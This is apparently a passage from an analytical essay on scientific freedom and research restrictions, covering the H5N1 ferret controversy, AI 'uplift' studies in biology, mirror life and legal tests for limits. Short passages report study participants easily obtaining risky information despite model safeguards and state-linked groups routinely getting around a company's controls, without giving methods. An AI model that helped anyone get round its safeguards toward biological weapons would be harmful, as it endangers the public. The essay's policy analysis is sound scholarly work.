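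The argument strongly supports publication, at least among scientists. Polanyi thought that researchers who could not see one another's results would soon run out of worthwhile problems. Dummett, however, distinguishes scientists' freedom to communicate among themselves, which progress requires, from their freedom to inform the public, which needs a separate justification. So the argument might allow a system in which researchers share hazardous results only with approved colleagues. The argument gives little support to secret commercial research. Polanyi deliberately set aside industrial and government laboratories, and a company that reads everyone's papers but publishes nothing benefits from the exchange of results without contributing to it.

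Mill's reasoning also needs adjustment before it applies to information hazards. He opposed suppressing opinions partly because they might be true, but a hazardous finding is dangerous because it is true. He wrote that nobody thinks actions should be as free as opinions, and experiments are actions. His point about fallibility still applies to the officials who estimate the danger, because if they forbid everyone to test their estimate, they may never learn if it is wrong.

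### Democracy

In 1792 the mathematician Condorcet advised the French legislature on how the new regime should organise science and education. He wrote that no public power should have the authority to prevent the development of new truths that contradict its policies or current interests. German liberals took a similar view. The historian Friedrich Dahlmann, whose proposal put freedom of science into a German draft list of basic rights in 1848, insisted that science must remain able to inconvenience governments.

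In *Science and Democracy*, Hilligardt and Wilholt give a modern version of the argument for keeping science free. Citizens can use their votes to advance their interests and values only if they have reliable beliefs about what a policy will do. Policies take effect through complicated natural, technical and economic processes, so citizens depend on scientists to work out the results. Politicians therefore have strong incentives to influence what scientists find. To prevent such influence, Hilligardt and Wilholt argue for a separation of powers between science and government, which would keep decisions about research out of politicians' hands.

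Wilholt's example is a NASA satellite, the Deep Space Climate Observatory, which was meant to measure how much sunlight the Earth reflects, an important and controversial quantity in climate science. The satellite had been a favourite project of Al Gore when he was vice-president. Under George W. Bush, NASA put the nearly finished satellite into storage, saying that launching it would cost too much. Wilholt suspected that NASA had acted under political pressure or in anticipation of it, though he offered no direct evidence. The satellite was launched in 2015. If his suspicion was right, freedom to publish would not have helped, because without the satellite scientists had no data to publish.

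The argument from democracy therefore covers the choice of research questions as well as publication. It also supports public funding, since citizens could never afford the necessary research themselves. It supports the independence of scientific institutions more strongly than that of individual scientists, and it covers only research that matters politically. Voters need to know about the climate and toxic chemicals, but the geology of Mars hardly affects how anyone should vote. Wilholt concedes that the boundary is hard to draw, because a project's political importance may be hidden in its details.

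This argument gives companies no right to secrecy and may even count against them. Hilligardt and Wilholt want science to be independent of any actor with power comparable to a government's. A company that hides evidence of its product's dangers keeps knowledge from voters, just as a minister might.

They also think science should respond to citizens' values. They draw on Kitcher's ideal, in which the right research priorities are those that well-informed representatives of different points of view would agree on after discussion. That ideal could allow a parliament to forbid an experiment after an open debate about its dangers, but not to stop a study because the findings would embarrass it. Brown and Guston (2009) go further in *Science, democracy and the right to research* and treat the claim to such a right mainly as a way to start a public debate about which research deserves support.

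### Autonomy

The argument from autonomy applies even to a private person with an odd question whose answer would be useless and politically irrelevant, a case the previous arguments do little to support. People need knowledge to choose their aims sensibly and to pursue them, so if they are entitled to run their own lives, they must be entitled to look for that knowledge. The philosopher Johann Gottlieb Fichte inferred a human right to investigate every possible object of thought, in every direction and without limit.

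This argument protects the choice of question and method, for amateurs as much as for professors. The right does not depend on publication, so someone who tells nobody what she finds has it too. The argument also supports publication, because readers need other people's findings to make up their own minds. Thomas Scanlon developed this idea into a theory of free speech.

But the argument only gives others a reason not to obstruct people who inquire by their own efforts. It does not oblige anyone to fund them, and most academic science today is collaborative and publicly funded. Wilholt compares it with road building: public roads add to everyone's freedom of movement, yet nobody demands freedom for road builders. The argument also applies poorly to companies, which have no lives of their own to lead and whose staff usually investigate what they are assigned. Concern for autonomy is also a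 reason to stop some research, because the people an experiment might kill have their own lives to lead.

In *Democracy, individual rights and the regulation of science* (2009), the legal scholar James Weinstein proposes that American judges should ask whether a restriction on research really affects fundamental individual rights or mainly concerns the general welfare, which is a matter for elected representatives. Under that test, a scientist could take the argument from autonomy to court, but the arguments from benefit and discovery would mostly belong in the legislature.

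### A more transmissible virus and a secret AI method

Suppose a virologist wants public money to make an animal virus spread more easily between people, hoping to learn which viruses are likely to cause the next pandemic. The argument from benefit can't settle whether to fund her until somebody estimates how much the study would help with vaccines and surveillance, and how likely it is to start or enable an epidemic. The argument from discovery gives her some support because her results might be unexpected, but if a funder turns her down, scientists lose only one of many ways to study transmission. The argument from autonomy is a reason to respect her curiosity, but it doesn't entitle her to the grant or give her a right to risk strangers' lives.

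The argument from democracy supports letting citizens know some of what she would find. They have an interest in learning whether the virus could cause a pandemic and how safe the laboratory is, and a government that paid for the work would have a motive to hide an accident. But citizens can vote on these matters without knowing exactly how she changed the virus.

Which restrictions are worst therefore depends on the argument. Refusing the virologist a grant hardly affects her autonomy, but a criminal ban does, because it would stop her even if she paid for the work herself. If a journal prints her conclusions and withholds the details, voters still learn what they need, but other scientists cannot check her work or build on it. The argument from discovery thus most strongly supports publishing the details that would be most useful to a murderer.

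Suppose an AI company finds a way to train much more capable models and keeps it secret. The argument from benefit may favour the company if its products are good. It may even favour the secrecy, because a firm that cannot keep an advantage has less reason to invest in finding one. The argument from discovery gives the company little support, since nobody outside can use the result. Under the argument from democracy, the secrecy is a problem, because people deciding how to regulate AI need to know roughly what the models can do and what harm they might cause.

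That does not mean the company should publish everything. Publishing the training method would make it available to anyone who wanted to misuse it, and voters could manage without it. A duty to disclose what a model can do and how it might be dangerous would give voters most of the information they need. The argument from democracy also counts against letting ministers decide which AI research may go ahead, at least if they could use that power to block unwelcome findings about systems the government uses.

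The company may well have a stronger claim under German law than these arguments would support. Only the argument from benefit gives much support to work that nobody outside the company can see, and it fails to support such work if the work looks likely to do more harm than good.

### Freedom as a means

The arguments from benefit, discovery and democracy all value scientific freedom for what it produces. Raffaela Kunz objected to this reasoning in Verfassungsblog's *As Open as Necessary?* (October 2025), which discusses a draft EU recommendation on research security, meaning measures to protect research from espionage, foreign interference and misuse. The draft mentions academic freedom 19 times, but Kunz found that it values freedom and openness because they lead to innovation and competitiveness. She argued that if science is free only when it serves outside ends, its freedom "ceases to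 be freedom at all". An official who sees that freedom as a means to useful results can withdraw it once the results look harmful, or merely unprofitable. Kunz suggests that the duty recognised in Commission v Hungary, to protect universities' autonomy from threats of any origin, could also extend to this threat.

Polanyi had a similar worry, even though he defended free science as the most efficient kind. According to Hartl's *Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science*, Polanyi partly blamed a pragmatist view of science for the totalitarian denial of academic freedom. He also urged universities to seek public support on their "own genuine grounds", and thought it was badly mistaken to believe that the public cared only about wealth and power.

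Wilholt takes the other side. According to the book's cover, knowledge is not a value in itself, but the freedom of research serves important goods and nobody should give it up lightly. A freedom valued as a means need not be as fragile as Kunz fears. A government can adopt a general rule against interference because officials so often misjudge which research is harmful, and dropping the rule whenever an official thought a result was harmful would defeat its purpose. The argument from democracy is particularly hard to use to justify restrictions. If the freedom exists to stop those in power from selecting what citizens know, they cannot suspend it because they dislike a finding.

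Even if free inquiry is valuable in itself, as Kunz argues, so are the lives of the people an engineered virus might kill. It is hard to believe that understanding one virus better could be worth a million deaths. Özmen (2024) notes in *Academic freedom* that even the German guarantee can be limited to protect life and health. Kunz also accepts that protecting research from misuse is a legitimate aim, and wants the measures to be strictly necessary and proportionate.

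Her view makes more difference when the danger is small. If inquiry has value of its own, banning even a useless project takes something from the scientist, so a government can justify a ban only by showing that the project could do harm. The reply about mass death works only if the research could realistically cause it.

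## The argument for forbidding some research

Hardly anyone would defend an experiment that was likely to kill a million people. The experiments people actually argue about will probably harm nobody, and the case for forbidding them rests on a small chance of something terrible. It has five premises:

1. Some research results would make it possible to kill very large numbers of people.
2. Someone might use such a result deliberately, or let a dangerous organism escape by accident.
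3. Nobody can recall the knowledge once it is out.
4. Vaccines, drugs and other defences would not arrive in time.
5. The benefits are smaller than the expected harm, or scientists could get them in a safer way.

*Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Galvani, 2014) takes the fifth premise from the 1947 Nuremberg Code, a founding statement of research ethics. The Code allows scientists to risk human life only for humanitarian benefits that are large enough to offset the risk and that safer methods cannot achieve.

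The argument for a ban holds only if all five premises are true. If every clinic had a good vaccine, for example, the fourth premise would be false and the argument would fail, no matter how deadly the virus was.

### A bird flu that spread between ferrets

In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, told a conference in Malta that his team had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread between ferrets. As Lewis and colleagues recount, the natural virus was quite lethal in people but did not spread reliably between them. Another virologist, Yoshihiro Kawaoka, also concluded, from a different experiment, that H5N1 might become contagious among humans.

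Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, estimated how many people such a virus could kill. They assumed that it would infect 24% to 38% of the world's population, as past flu pandemics had, and that it would kill between 1% of the people it infected, if it had become much milder, and 60%, roughly the recorded death rate for H5N1. For a world population of 7 billion, they reported a range of 2 million to 1.4 billion deaths. Those totals were wrong, and the journal later published an erratum. Multiplying the inputs gives about 17 million to 1.6 billion. The old range still appears in other work, such as *Gain-of-Function Research*, a 2016 ethical analysis.

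In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (January 2015), Fouchier called death tolls of this size unrealistic. His viruses had adapted to ferrets, so they would probably spread less well in people. Doctors rarely test people with mild H5N1, so the true death rate could be far below 60%. No ferret that caught the virus through the air had died.

Lipsitch and Inglesby, in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, answered that only six ferrets had caught the virus that way. All six survived, but that is compatible with a death rate as high as 46%. They also pointed out that Fouchier had first described the virus he had made as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make".

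Nobody knows what the virus would do in people, and testing it on them would be unethical. But the first premise requires only that mass death be a realistic possibility, so it doesn't depend on the 60% figure. Even at a death rate of 1%, a flu that spread like earlier pandemics would kill about 17 million people.

### Two estimates of the same accident

The two sides disagreed much more about the chance of an escape. Both started from the same US records, which show four infections in high-containment laboratories over 2,044 laboratory-years. From these, Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated that each laboratory had at least a 0.2% chance per year of someone catching a pathogen they were working on. Other records, from a US government institute's laboratories, suggested about one infection for every 100 years of full-time work. Lipsitch and Inglesby then multiplied the chance of infection by the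 chance that one infection would spread out of control, which ranged from 5% to 60% across different models.

Fouchier pointed out that none of the four infections involved a virus. He therefore put the starting risk below one in 70,000 for each worker each year. He then divided it by ten for his laboratory's sealed cabinets, training and rule of working in pairs, by about three for vaccination, and by five for antiviral drugs. He also divided the chance of onward spread by 100 because a vaccinated and treated worker would shed less virus, by another 100 for quarantine, and by two because the virus spread less well than pandemic flu.

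| | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier, for his own laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Infection of a worker | At least 0.2% per laboratory-year, or 1% per full-time worker-year | Below 1 in 10 million per worker-year |
| Chance that one infection spreads | 5% to 60% | 0.00025% to 0.003% |
| Resulting risk | 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory-year, or 0.05% to 0.6% per worker-year | Less than once in 33 billion years, with ten workers |
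| Expected deaths per laboratory-year | About 1,700 to 1.6 million, with the multiplication corrected | No figure; he calls the risk negligible |

Lipsitch and Inglesby called the factor of ten for better equipment arbitrary, and Fouchier had written that he assumed it. They also objected to his statistics, because after a given number of years without an accident, the true rate could still be as high as three divided by that number. They thought vaccines and drugs would cut a worker's infectiousness by a factor of five to eight, not 100, and that the original records already reflected the use of vaccines for many pathogens. Their best example was three recent incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, in which staff had taken dangerous material out of a secure laboratory because they believed it was harmless. Sealed cabinets and vaccinations at that laboratory don't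 protect workers who receive the material at another one.

That example seriously undermines Fouchier's figure, because he multiplied the effects of his safeguards together as if they were independent. One unnoticed mistake can defeat several at once. A worker who doesn't know she was exposed won't take antiviral drugs or go into quarantine. If the chance of a mistake that bypassed all the safeguards and started an outbreak were only one in a million a year, the risk would be more than 30,000 times his estimate.

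His critics' estimate has problems as well. It is based on four infections, none of them viral, and they conceded that flu laboratories may be safer than the average in the records. The corrected range of expected deaths, from less than two thousand to more than a million and a half, is too wide to support a firm conclusion. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports that a later and far more detailed assessment by Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy, put the yearly chance of a pandemic from an accident in this kind of research at 0.002% to 0.1% across the whole United States. That is lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures, which are for a single laboratory, but far higher than once in 33 billion years.

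*Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* cites more than 50 documented accidental exposures to high-consequence pathogens between 1975 and 2016, including three laboratory-associated outbreaks of SARS. Few people died, but small risks add up across laboratories and years. By 2017, 14 laboratories were working on bird flu viruses modified to spread through the air between mammals. If each laboratory has a 0.2% yearly chance of an infection, ten laboratories working for a decade have an 18% chance of at least one infection between them.

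Fouchier (2015) later objected that most of these safety arguments apply equally to natural pathogens, so they cannot justify shutting down one line of research. He is right that natural viruses also escape. But a natural bird flu that rarely passes between people will probably infect a worker and spread no further, while the disputed experiments were meant to produce a virus that would keep spreading from person to person.

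### Whether AI helps a novice

Researchers can estimate the rate of accidents from records, but deliberate attacks with engineered pathogens have almost no history. *Gain-of-Function Research* describes the risk of misuse as especially difficult, perhaps impossible, to estimate with confidence. Researchers have instead tried to measure whether AI makes misuse easier. They call the extra ability a person gets from AI "uplift".

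METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Two studies published in February 2026 tested whether such models help beginners and reached different conclusions.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments problems to solve on a computer. Some had only the internet, while others also had several AI models, and the longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores. The models alone often did better than novices using them. Nearly 90% of participants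 reported little difficulty in getting risky information despite the models' safeguards.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, put 153 novices in a real laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and AI models with the safety filters off, and 76 to use the internet alone. The novices received training only in safety and how to use AI. Their tasks modelled the steps for producing a virus, using a harmless one as a stand-in. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet-only group. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

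The studies don't contradict each other, since answering questions about an experiment is different from doing it. But the laboratory result is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, and it usually got further before failing. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. These results fit well with either a modest benefit or no benefit.

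Hong and colleagues suspected that the AI group did not do better because text is a poor way to teach manual skills. In November 2026 Rodriguez, Mak and Admans offered another explanation in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, based on the participants' notebooks and chat records. For one crucial task, the original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen the right materials. Only 29 had used the right materials in the right way, and 12 of those succeeded. So up to 41% of the people who started correctly may have managed the manual work, rather than the 21% implied by the earlier count. Many of the rest had followed bad advice from the models, and the 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. Nobody can know whether the others would have failed anyway, and the reanalysis comes partly from SecureBio, an organisation that campaigns against biological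 risks. It is still a good reason not to treat the 2025 result as a lasting limit.

Smaller trials show much the same pattern. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a planning trial in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 produced an uplift of 2.53 times. It also lists two hands-on trials. The first, with eight participants, found no evidence of uplift, and the second, with ten, had a trend in favour of AI but was too small to establish it. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) reports that a planning trial of the company's new model did not produce a statistically significant result. The evidence that AI helps with planning is much better than the evidence that it helps with laboratory work, and the one large laboratory trial used models that are now well over a year old.

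Test results may also depend on who is tested. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with some university biology may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask better questions and spot wrong answers. States may gain relatively little, since they already have experts, but a small improvement matters more in a programme that has staff and equipment. A disclosure from Anthropic also suggests that skilled users matter. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that the company said in September 2026 that it had stopped five possible attempts to use its models in ways that could support biological weapons. Two involved researchers who wanted help with gain-of-function work on dangerous viruses. Anthropic did not think the cases showed an imminent threat, but took them as evidence that state-linked groups with serious research programmes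 routinely get around its controls.

The practical difficulty of laboratory work may be a weak safeguard against misuse. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, by Jia, Bostock and Mak, argues that the simplest forms of misuse need only basic laboratory skills. Machines may also take over some of the manual work. Stuff, a South African technology site, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5 had designed and run 36,000 biological experiments through a robotic laboratory, with humans setting the goal. But skill is only one obstacle among several. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that the forecasters it surveyed expected even a fivefold uplift in a future laboratory trial to be accompanied by only a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak.

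The International AI Safety Report 2026, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, records that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Being unable to rule out misuse is a sensible reason for a company to release a product more carefully, but it is a weak basis for banning research, because almost no one can rule out misuse of anything. The evidence on AI makes the second premise more plausible than it was in 2023, but it doesn't provide a probability to use in a calculation.

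### Ten laboratories and one mistake

The third premise is hard to deny, since nobody can unpublish a result. The usual reply is that a ban is pointless because somebody else will find the same thing. The bird flu case gives this reply some support, because two teams used different methods to make the virus spread between ferrets. Every mutation in Fouchier's virus also already existed in some natural strain, though no strain had them all.

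AI could make rediscovery faster. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) now tests whether coding agents can rebuild biological AI tools when the developers have published only part of what they did. If the agents can, withholding a tool would be less effective at preventing misuse, as AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) explains.

A dangerous discovery is also more likely to be released when many laboratories could make it, even if all of them are careful and well-intentioned. Suppose ten laboratories make the same discovery, which really is too dangerous to release, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one releases it is about 65%. With twenty laboratories, it is about 88%. The most optimistic laboratory in effect decides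 for all of them, a problem that Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named the unilateralist's curse.

The 65% figure holds only if the laboratories make their mistakes independently. In practice they read the same papers and consult the same experts, so the true figure would be lower, though not below 10%. If they agreed to release the result only when at least six of the ten thought it safe, the chance of a mistaken release would fall to about one in 7,000.

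Giving each laboratory a veto would create the opposite problem. If the discovery were harmless and each laboratory had a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous, there would be a 65% chance that at least one would block it. The arithmetic is therefore a strong argument for having the laboratories decide together, but only a weak one for forbidding the research.

### What defenders need to know

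The fourth premise is plausible for any virus that spreads quickly. Scientists published the genome of the virus that causes Covid-19 in January 2020, and regulators in Britain and the United States authorised the first vaccines that December. That was extraordinarily fast for a vaccine, but by then about 1.5 million people had died, according to official counts.

But defenders learn from dangerous research too. The mousepox paper prompted work on smallpox drugs, and supporters of the ferret experiments hoped that the mutations would help officials recognise threatening strains in nature. The CDC used them this way when it sent teams to Cambodia after some of the mutations appeared in H5N1 there, and when it treated another bird flu, H7N9, as an immediate threat partly because it carried such mutations.

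Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that nobody knows whether those decisions were any better as a result. No one has identified a pandemic flu strain before its pandemic, so nobody can check whether the strains officials flagged were more dangerous than average. One mutation thought to make flu more virulent appeared in some samples of the 2009 pandemic virus and made no difference.

They also noticed a tension in Fouchier's position. He defended the safety of his viruses partly by arguing that adaptation to ferrets is not adaptation to humans. If so, the mutations he found are a poor guide to which viruses threaten humans, and the main public health benefit shrinks along with the risk. Fouchier thought the ferret experiments could still teach scientists a lot about how flu travels through the air, much as mouse experiments teach them about immunity. That is a fair defence of the work as basic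 science, but it gives less support to the claim that the work will help stop the next pandemic.

The fifth premise requires comparing the research with what else the same money and people could do. Lipsitch and Inglesby thought that other flu research and better surveillance would usually bring similar benefits with little or no risk of a pandemic. The appeal to unexpected discoveries does little to support the riskier research, since the safer projects might lead to them too.

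Even so, the research would not have to achieve much to be worthwhile. Fouchier noted that natural flu pandemics come about once every thirty years, which is a chance of roughly 3% a year. If an experiment made natural pandemics 1% less likely, it would lower that yearly chance by about 0.03 percentage points, which is within the range that Lipsitch and Inglesby gave for the risk from one laboratory. But nobody has shown that these experiments make natural pandemics even that much less likely, or that safer work could not do the same.

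### Expected deaths

Suppose a project has a 1-in-100,000 chance each year of causing 10 million deaths, which amounts to 100 expected deaths a year. If its findings also lead to better vaccines that save 50 lives a year, the project can be expected to do more harm than good.

If the probability is ten times higher, the expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year, and a ban looks right even if the vaccines save far more people than anyone predicted. If it is ten times lower, the expected toll is 10, and a ban would cause more deaths than it prevented. A tenfold error is therefore enough to change whether a ban is justified, and in the bird flu dispute the experts' estimates differed by a factor of millions. When the estimates are this uncertain, safer alternatives matter more than the expected toll, because a funder who can get most of the benefit without the risk doesn't need to know the exact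 probability.

Suppose that another team would make the same discovery five years later anyway. If the danger comes from the knowledge, a ban prevents five years of risk instead of fifty, or 500 expected deaths instead of 5,000. But the world also goes without the vaccines for only five years, which leads to 250 deaths instead of 2,500. The ban's net gain falls from 2,500 lives to 250, but it is still a gain, so the objection that others will make the discovery anyway doesn't defeat the argument by itself.

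If a ban only delays dangerous research, the harm the ban itself does matters more. If enforcing it and scaring scientists away from harmless work do as much harm as 1,000 deaths, the ban is worth having if it delays the research by fifty years but not if it delays it by five. The timing also matters, because a five-year delay covers most of the dangerous period if a drug that would remove most of the danger is five years away.

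If the danger is that the virus will escape during the experiment, another team's plan to do the same experiment doesn't justify doing it, because a second laboratory adds to the risk of an escape.

Calculating expected deaths also gives a steady loss of 100 people a year the same weight as a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of losing 10 million at once. A government could reasonably regard the second as worse, since a disaster that large would also destroy hospitals, economies and perhaps public order. That would favour more caution than the calculation does, but the government would still have to estimate the probability.

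### Mirror life

The strongest candidate for an outright ban is the creation of a mirror organism, which nobody has yet achieved. Many biological molecules come in two forms that are mirror images, like a pair of gloves, and living things mostly use only one of the two. Chan and colleagues give the examples of amino acids, which are left-handed in nature, and DNA, which is right-handed. A mirror organism would have all of these reversed.

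In December 2024, 38 scientists published *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life* in the journal *Science*. Some of them, including the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala, had worked towards making mirror cells themselves. They argued that immune systems recognise bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules, so people, animals and plants might have little defence against mirror bacteria. Most of the viruses and other organisms that keep ordinary bacteria in check could not attack them either. In the worst case, mirror bacteria would spread through the environment and cause fatal infections in many species. They thought that building a mirror bacterium would take at least a decade. They recommended that nobody build one, and that funders make clear they will not support such work, unless compelling new evidence shows it to be safe.

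All five premises look stronger for mirror life than for bird flu. The possible harm is greater, and a mirror organism that became established could be as impossible to recall as a published result. Even if some antibiotics worked on human patients, no one could treat all the world's wild animals and crops. Most importantly, the known benefits come from mirror molecules, which may make more stable drugs that provoke less of an immune reaction. Chemists can make these molecules without making a living organism.

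The usual objections to a ban are also weaker for mirror cells. Two teams found the bird flu result within a short time of each other, but making a mirror cell would take skilled people years of expensive work, so a ban could delay it for much longer. Researchers working on defenses can also learn a good deal from harmless mirror molecules, for instance by testing how immune cells react to them.

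People who think a ban is premature have reasonable objections. Nobody has built even an ordinary bacterium entirely from non-living parts, so the danger is an inference about something that may never exist. Mirror bacteria might also find little to eat, because most of the food around them would have the wrong handedness, although the scientists who gave the warning replied that some nutrients have no handedness. Chemists who work on mirror molecules worry that funders and regulators will not distinguish a promising drug from a mirror cell. And a ban that rests on ignorance of the danger could last forever, which is also a problem with the German ruling on genetic engineering.

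That last objection has less force here, since research on molecules and computer models could change the estimate without anyone making the organism. A ban would also be less disruptive while mirror life is still far off, because no company depends on mirror bacteria and few scientists would have to give up a project. In ten years, laboratories, investors and careers might depend on the work.

The difficult part is deciding which steps towards a mirror cell to forbid. Scientists have met to discuss the warning, including at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025, and much of the debate has been about this question. The US funding ban of July 2026 covers the mirror cell itself, and forbidding that takes almost nothing away from medicine. The earlier the step, the more legitimate uses it has and the further it is from the danger, so the five premises give less support for forbidding it.

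## The legal and moral tests a restriction must pass

If an official estimates that the deaths expected from an experiment slightly outweigh its expected benefits, that is a good reason for the scientist to choose another project and for a funder to spend its money elsewhere. But if the scientist has a right to do research, the estimate isn't enough to justify a ban, because a right that gave way to every such estimate would protect only the work officials already approved of.

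People accept some harm from other freedoms. In *Crime-Facilitating Speech*, a 2005 article on speech that helps criminals, Volokh writes that free speech sometimes leads to deaths. The United States had more than 17,000 homicides a year at the time, and he accepts a few more as a consequence of the First Amendment. He does not say the same of information that could help someone kill tens of thousands of people at once.

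### What goes wrong with a simple calculation

In *Reconciling Regulation with Scientific Autonomy in Dual-use Research*, Evans, Selgelid and Simpson (2022) accept that governments may sometimes censor science. They think that if a laboratory found an easy way to make a pathogen as contagious, deadly and untreatable as smallpox, only an absolutist about scientific autonomy could insist that it be free to publish the method. But they worry about a regulator that could stop any project whenever it judged that the expected harm exceeded the expected benefit.

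Such a regulator will be blamed if it approves a study that later causes an outbreak, but not if it stops a study that would have led to a drug, because nobody will ever hear of the drug. When a study it approved succeeds, the scientists get the credit. Evans and colleagues therefore expect regulators to overestimate harms and underestimate benefits, even when acting in good faith. They base this prediction on regulators' incentives rather than on how regulators have behaved, and they concede that governments had not yet interfered heavily with dual-use research when they wrote.

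Unpredictable rulings also have a chilling effect, meaning that people abandon lawful work because they cannot tell whether the authorities will stop or punish it. Suppose a regulator would stop two of every hundred virology projects, but scientists can only tell that the two are among a certain twenty. Cautious scientists avoid all twenty, including the eighteen that the regulator would have allowed. The regulator has no record of those eighteen because nobody applied to do them.

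American judges disagreed about this effect in December 2025, in a case described in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fourth Circuit (2-1) Upholds Ban on Teaching Any Person How to Make* (2025). A federal law forbids teaching someone to make explosives or weapons of mass destruction while knowing that they intend to use the lesson for a violent federal crime. A man named Arthur gave such a lesson to an informant who said he was expecting federal agents at his house. Two of the three appeals judges upheld the law because they considered this kind of teaching practically a form of aiding the crime.

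In dissent, Judge Roger Gregory imagined a professor who is about to lecture on the physics of combustion and notices a listener whose T-shirt suggests a liking for violence. Prosecutors can sometimes prove knowledge by showing that a person ignored warning signs, so the professor might prefer to say nothing. Speakers can only guess at an audience's intentions, though they always know their own. The majority pointed out that this seemed to be one of the first prosecutions in the provision's 26 years, which suggests that guilty knowledge is not so easy to prove. But a low number of prosecutions is weak evidence about chilling, because people who were deterred from speaking would not be prosecuted either.

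Governments also use claims of danger to silence critics. Evans and colleagues call this a standard authoritarian move and cite accounts of censorship in the Soviet Union and South Africa. They also give examples from democracies: officials at the US Environmental Protection Agency tried to suppress climate change data in 2003, and Canada's Harper government gagged scientists whose work bore on climate policy. Evans and colleagues don't report that either government thought the research could kill anyone, so these cases are better evidence that democracies suppress inconvenient science than that they would use biosecurity as a pretext. Under a bare cost-benefit rule, though, a government wouldn't need that pretext, because it could count damage to an industry or a loss of public confidence as the harm.

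Evans and colleagues argue against telling regulators to give scientific freedom extra weight, because scientists still couldn't predict the result if officials decided case by case how much to add. They also argue against letting every project proceed until regulators have compelling evidence against it, because this would only postpone the chilling effect on research. They dismiss this second proposal too quickly, since scientists have less to fear from a regulator that can rarely meet that standard of evidence. But they are right that predictability requires rules, fixed in advance, about which dangers count and how far the state may restrict research. Courts have developed such rules for other rights.

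### Six questions under Article 52

The EU Charter has one general clause on limiting the rights it contains. Article 52(1) allows a limit only if the law provides for it, it respects the essence of the right, and it is proportionate, necessary and "genuinely" serves the general interest or protects other people's rights. A judge can work through this as six questions:

1. Basis in law: does a law authorise the restriction, in terms clear enough for people to follow?
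2. Essence: does the restriction leave the core of the right intact?
3. Legitimate aim: does it really serve a public interest such as health or security, or the rights of others?
4. Suitability: does it help to achieve that aim?
5. Necessity: would any milder measure achieve the aim equally well?
6. Balance: is the gain worth what the restriction costs the people whose freedom it limits?

A restriction that fails any of the six tests is unlawful. Requiring the law to be clear makes it less likely to deter lawful research, and the word "genuinely" gives judges a reason to check whether the government's stated aim is a pretext. The balance test still involves weighing harms against benefits, but only after the government has named a proper aim and shown that no milder restriction would achieve it.

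The essence test involves no weighing. *Limits on Limitations* argues that courts should apply it before proportionality, since a measure that compromises the essence of a right is automatically disproportionate. The Court of Justice has not said what the essence of scientific freedom is. If it included the freedom to attempt any experiment, a ban on building a mirror organism would be unlawful even if the ban were certain to save millions of lives. Judges therefore have good reason to define the essence narrowly, perhaps as a guarantee that the state will not dictate scientific conclusions or close down a whole field.

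There is also some doubt about which text governs. According to the official explanation on the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Article 52* page, Charter rights that correspond to rights in the European Convention carry the same limits as they do there. The explanation's list of those rights includes freedom of expression but not freedom of science, although the separate explanation of Article 13 refers to the Convention's limits on expression. Either way, a court would have to consider whether the restriction was necessary. Kunz, writing in Verfassungsblog, treats Article 52 as the standard for research-security measures such as vetting foreign students or screening a laboratory's funders, and thinks universities must have a decisive say in designing them.

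Judges can apply these tests more or less strictly. The German court that upheld the genetic engineering rules in 2010 applied a similar test, and it gave the legislature wide discretion because the harm might be irreversible. Kovács's account of academic freedom is stricter, requiring a limit to be unavoidable and "narrowly tailored" to a compelling interest. American courts use similar wording in censorship cases.

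### Strict scrutiny and the lighter tests

An American judge starts by classifying the rule, and the classification determines how much the government has to prove.

| What the rule does | Test | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Restricts speech because of its content | Strict scrutiny | A compelling interest, a narrowly drawn rule, and no less restrictive way to serve the interest |
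| Burdens speech for reasons unrelated to its content | Intermediate scrutiny | An important interest, and a burden on speech not much greater than it requires |
| Regulates conduct that is not speech | Rational basis | A reasonable connection to a legitimate aim |

A law against publishing the genome of a virus would fall in the top row. A law against demonstrating outside a laboratory at night, regardless of the protesters' message, would fall in the middle row, and a rule about laboratory ventilation would fall in the bottom row. Justice Neil Gorsuch, quoted by SCOTUSblog, noted that a regulation rarely survives strict scrutiny, whereas nearly everything passes the rational-basis test.

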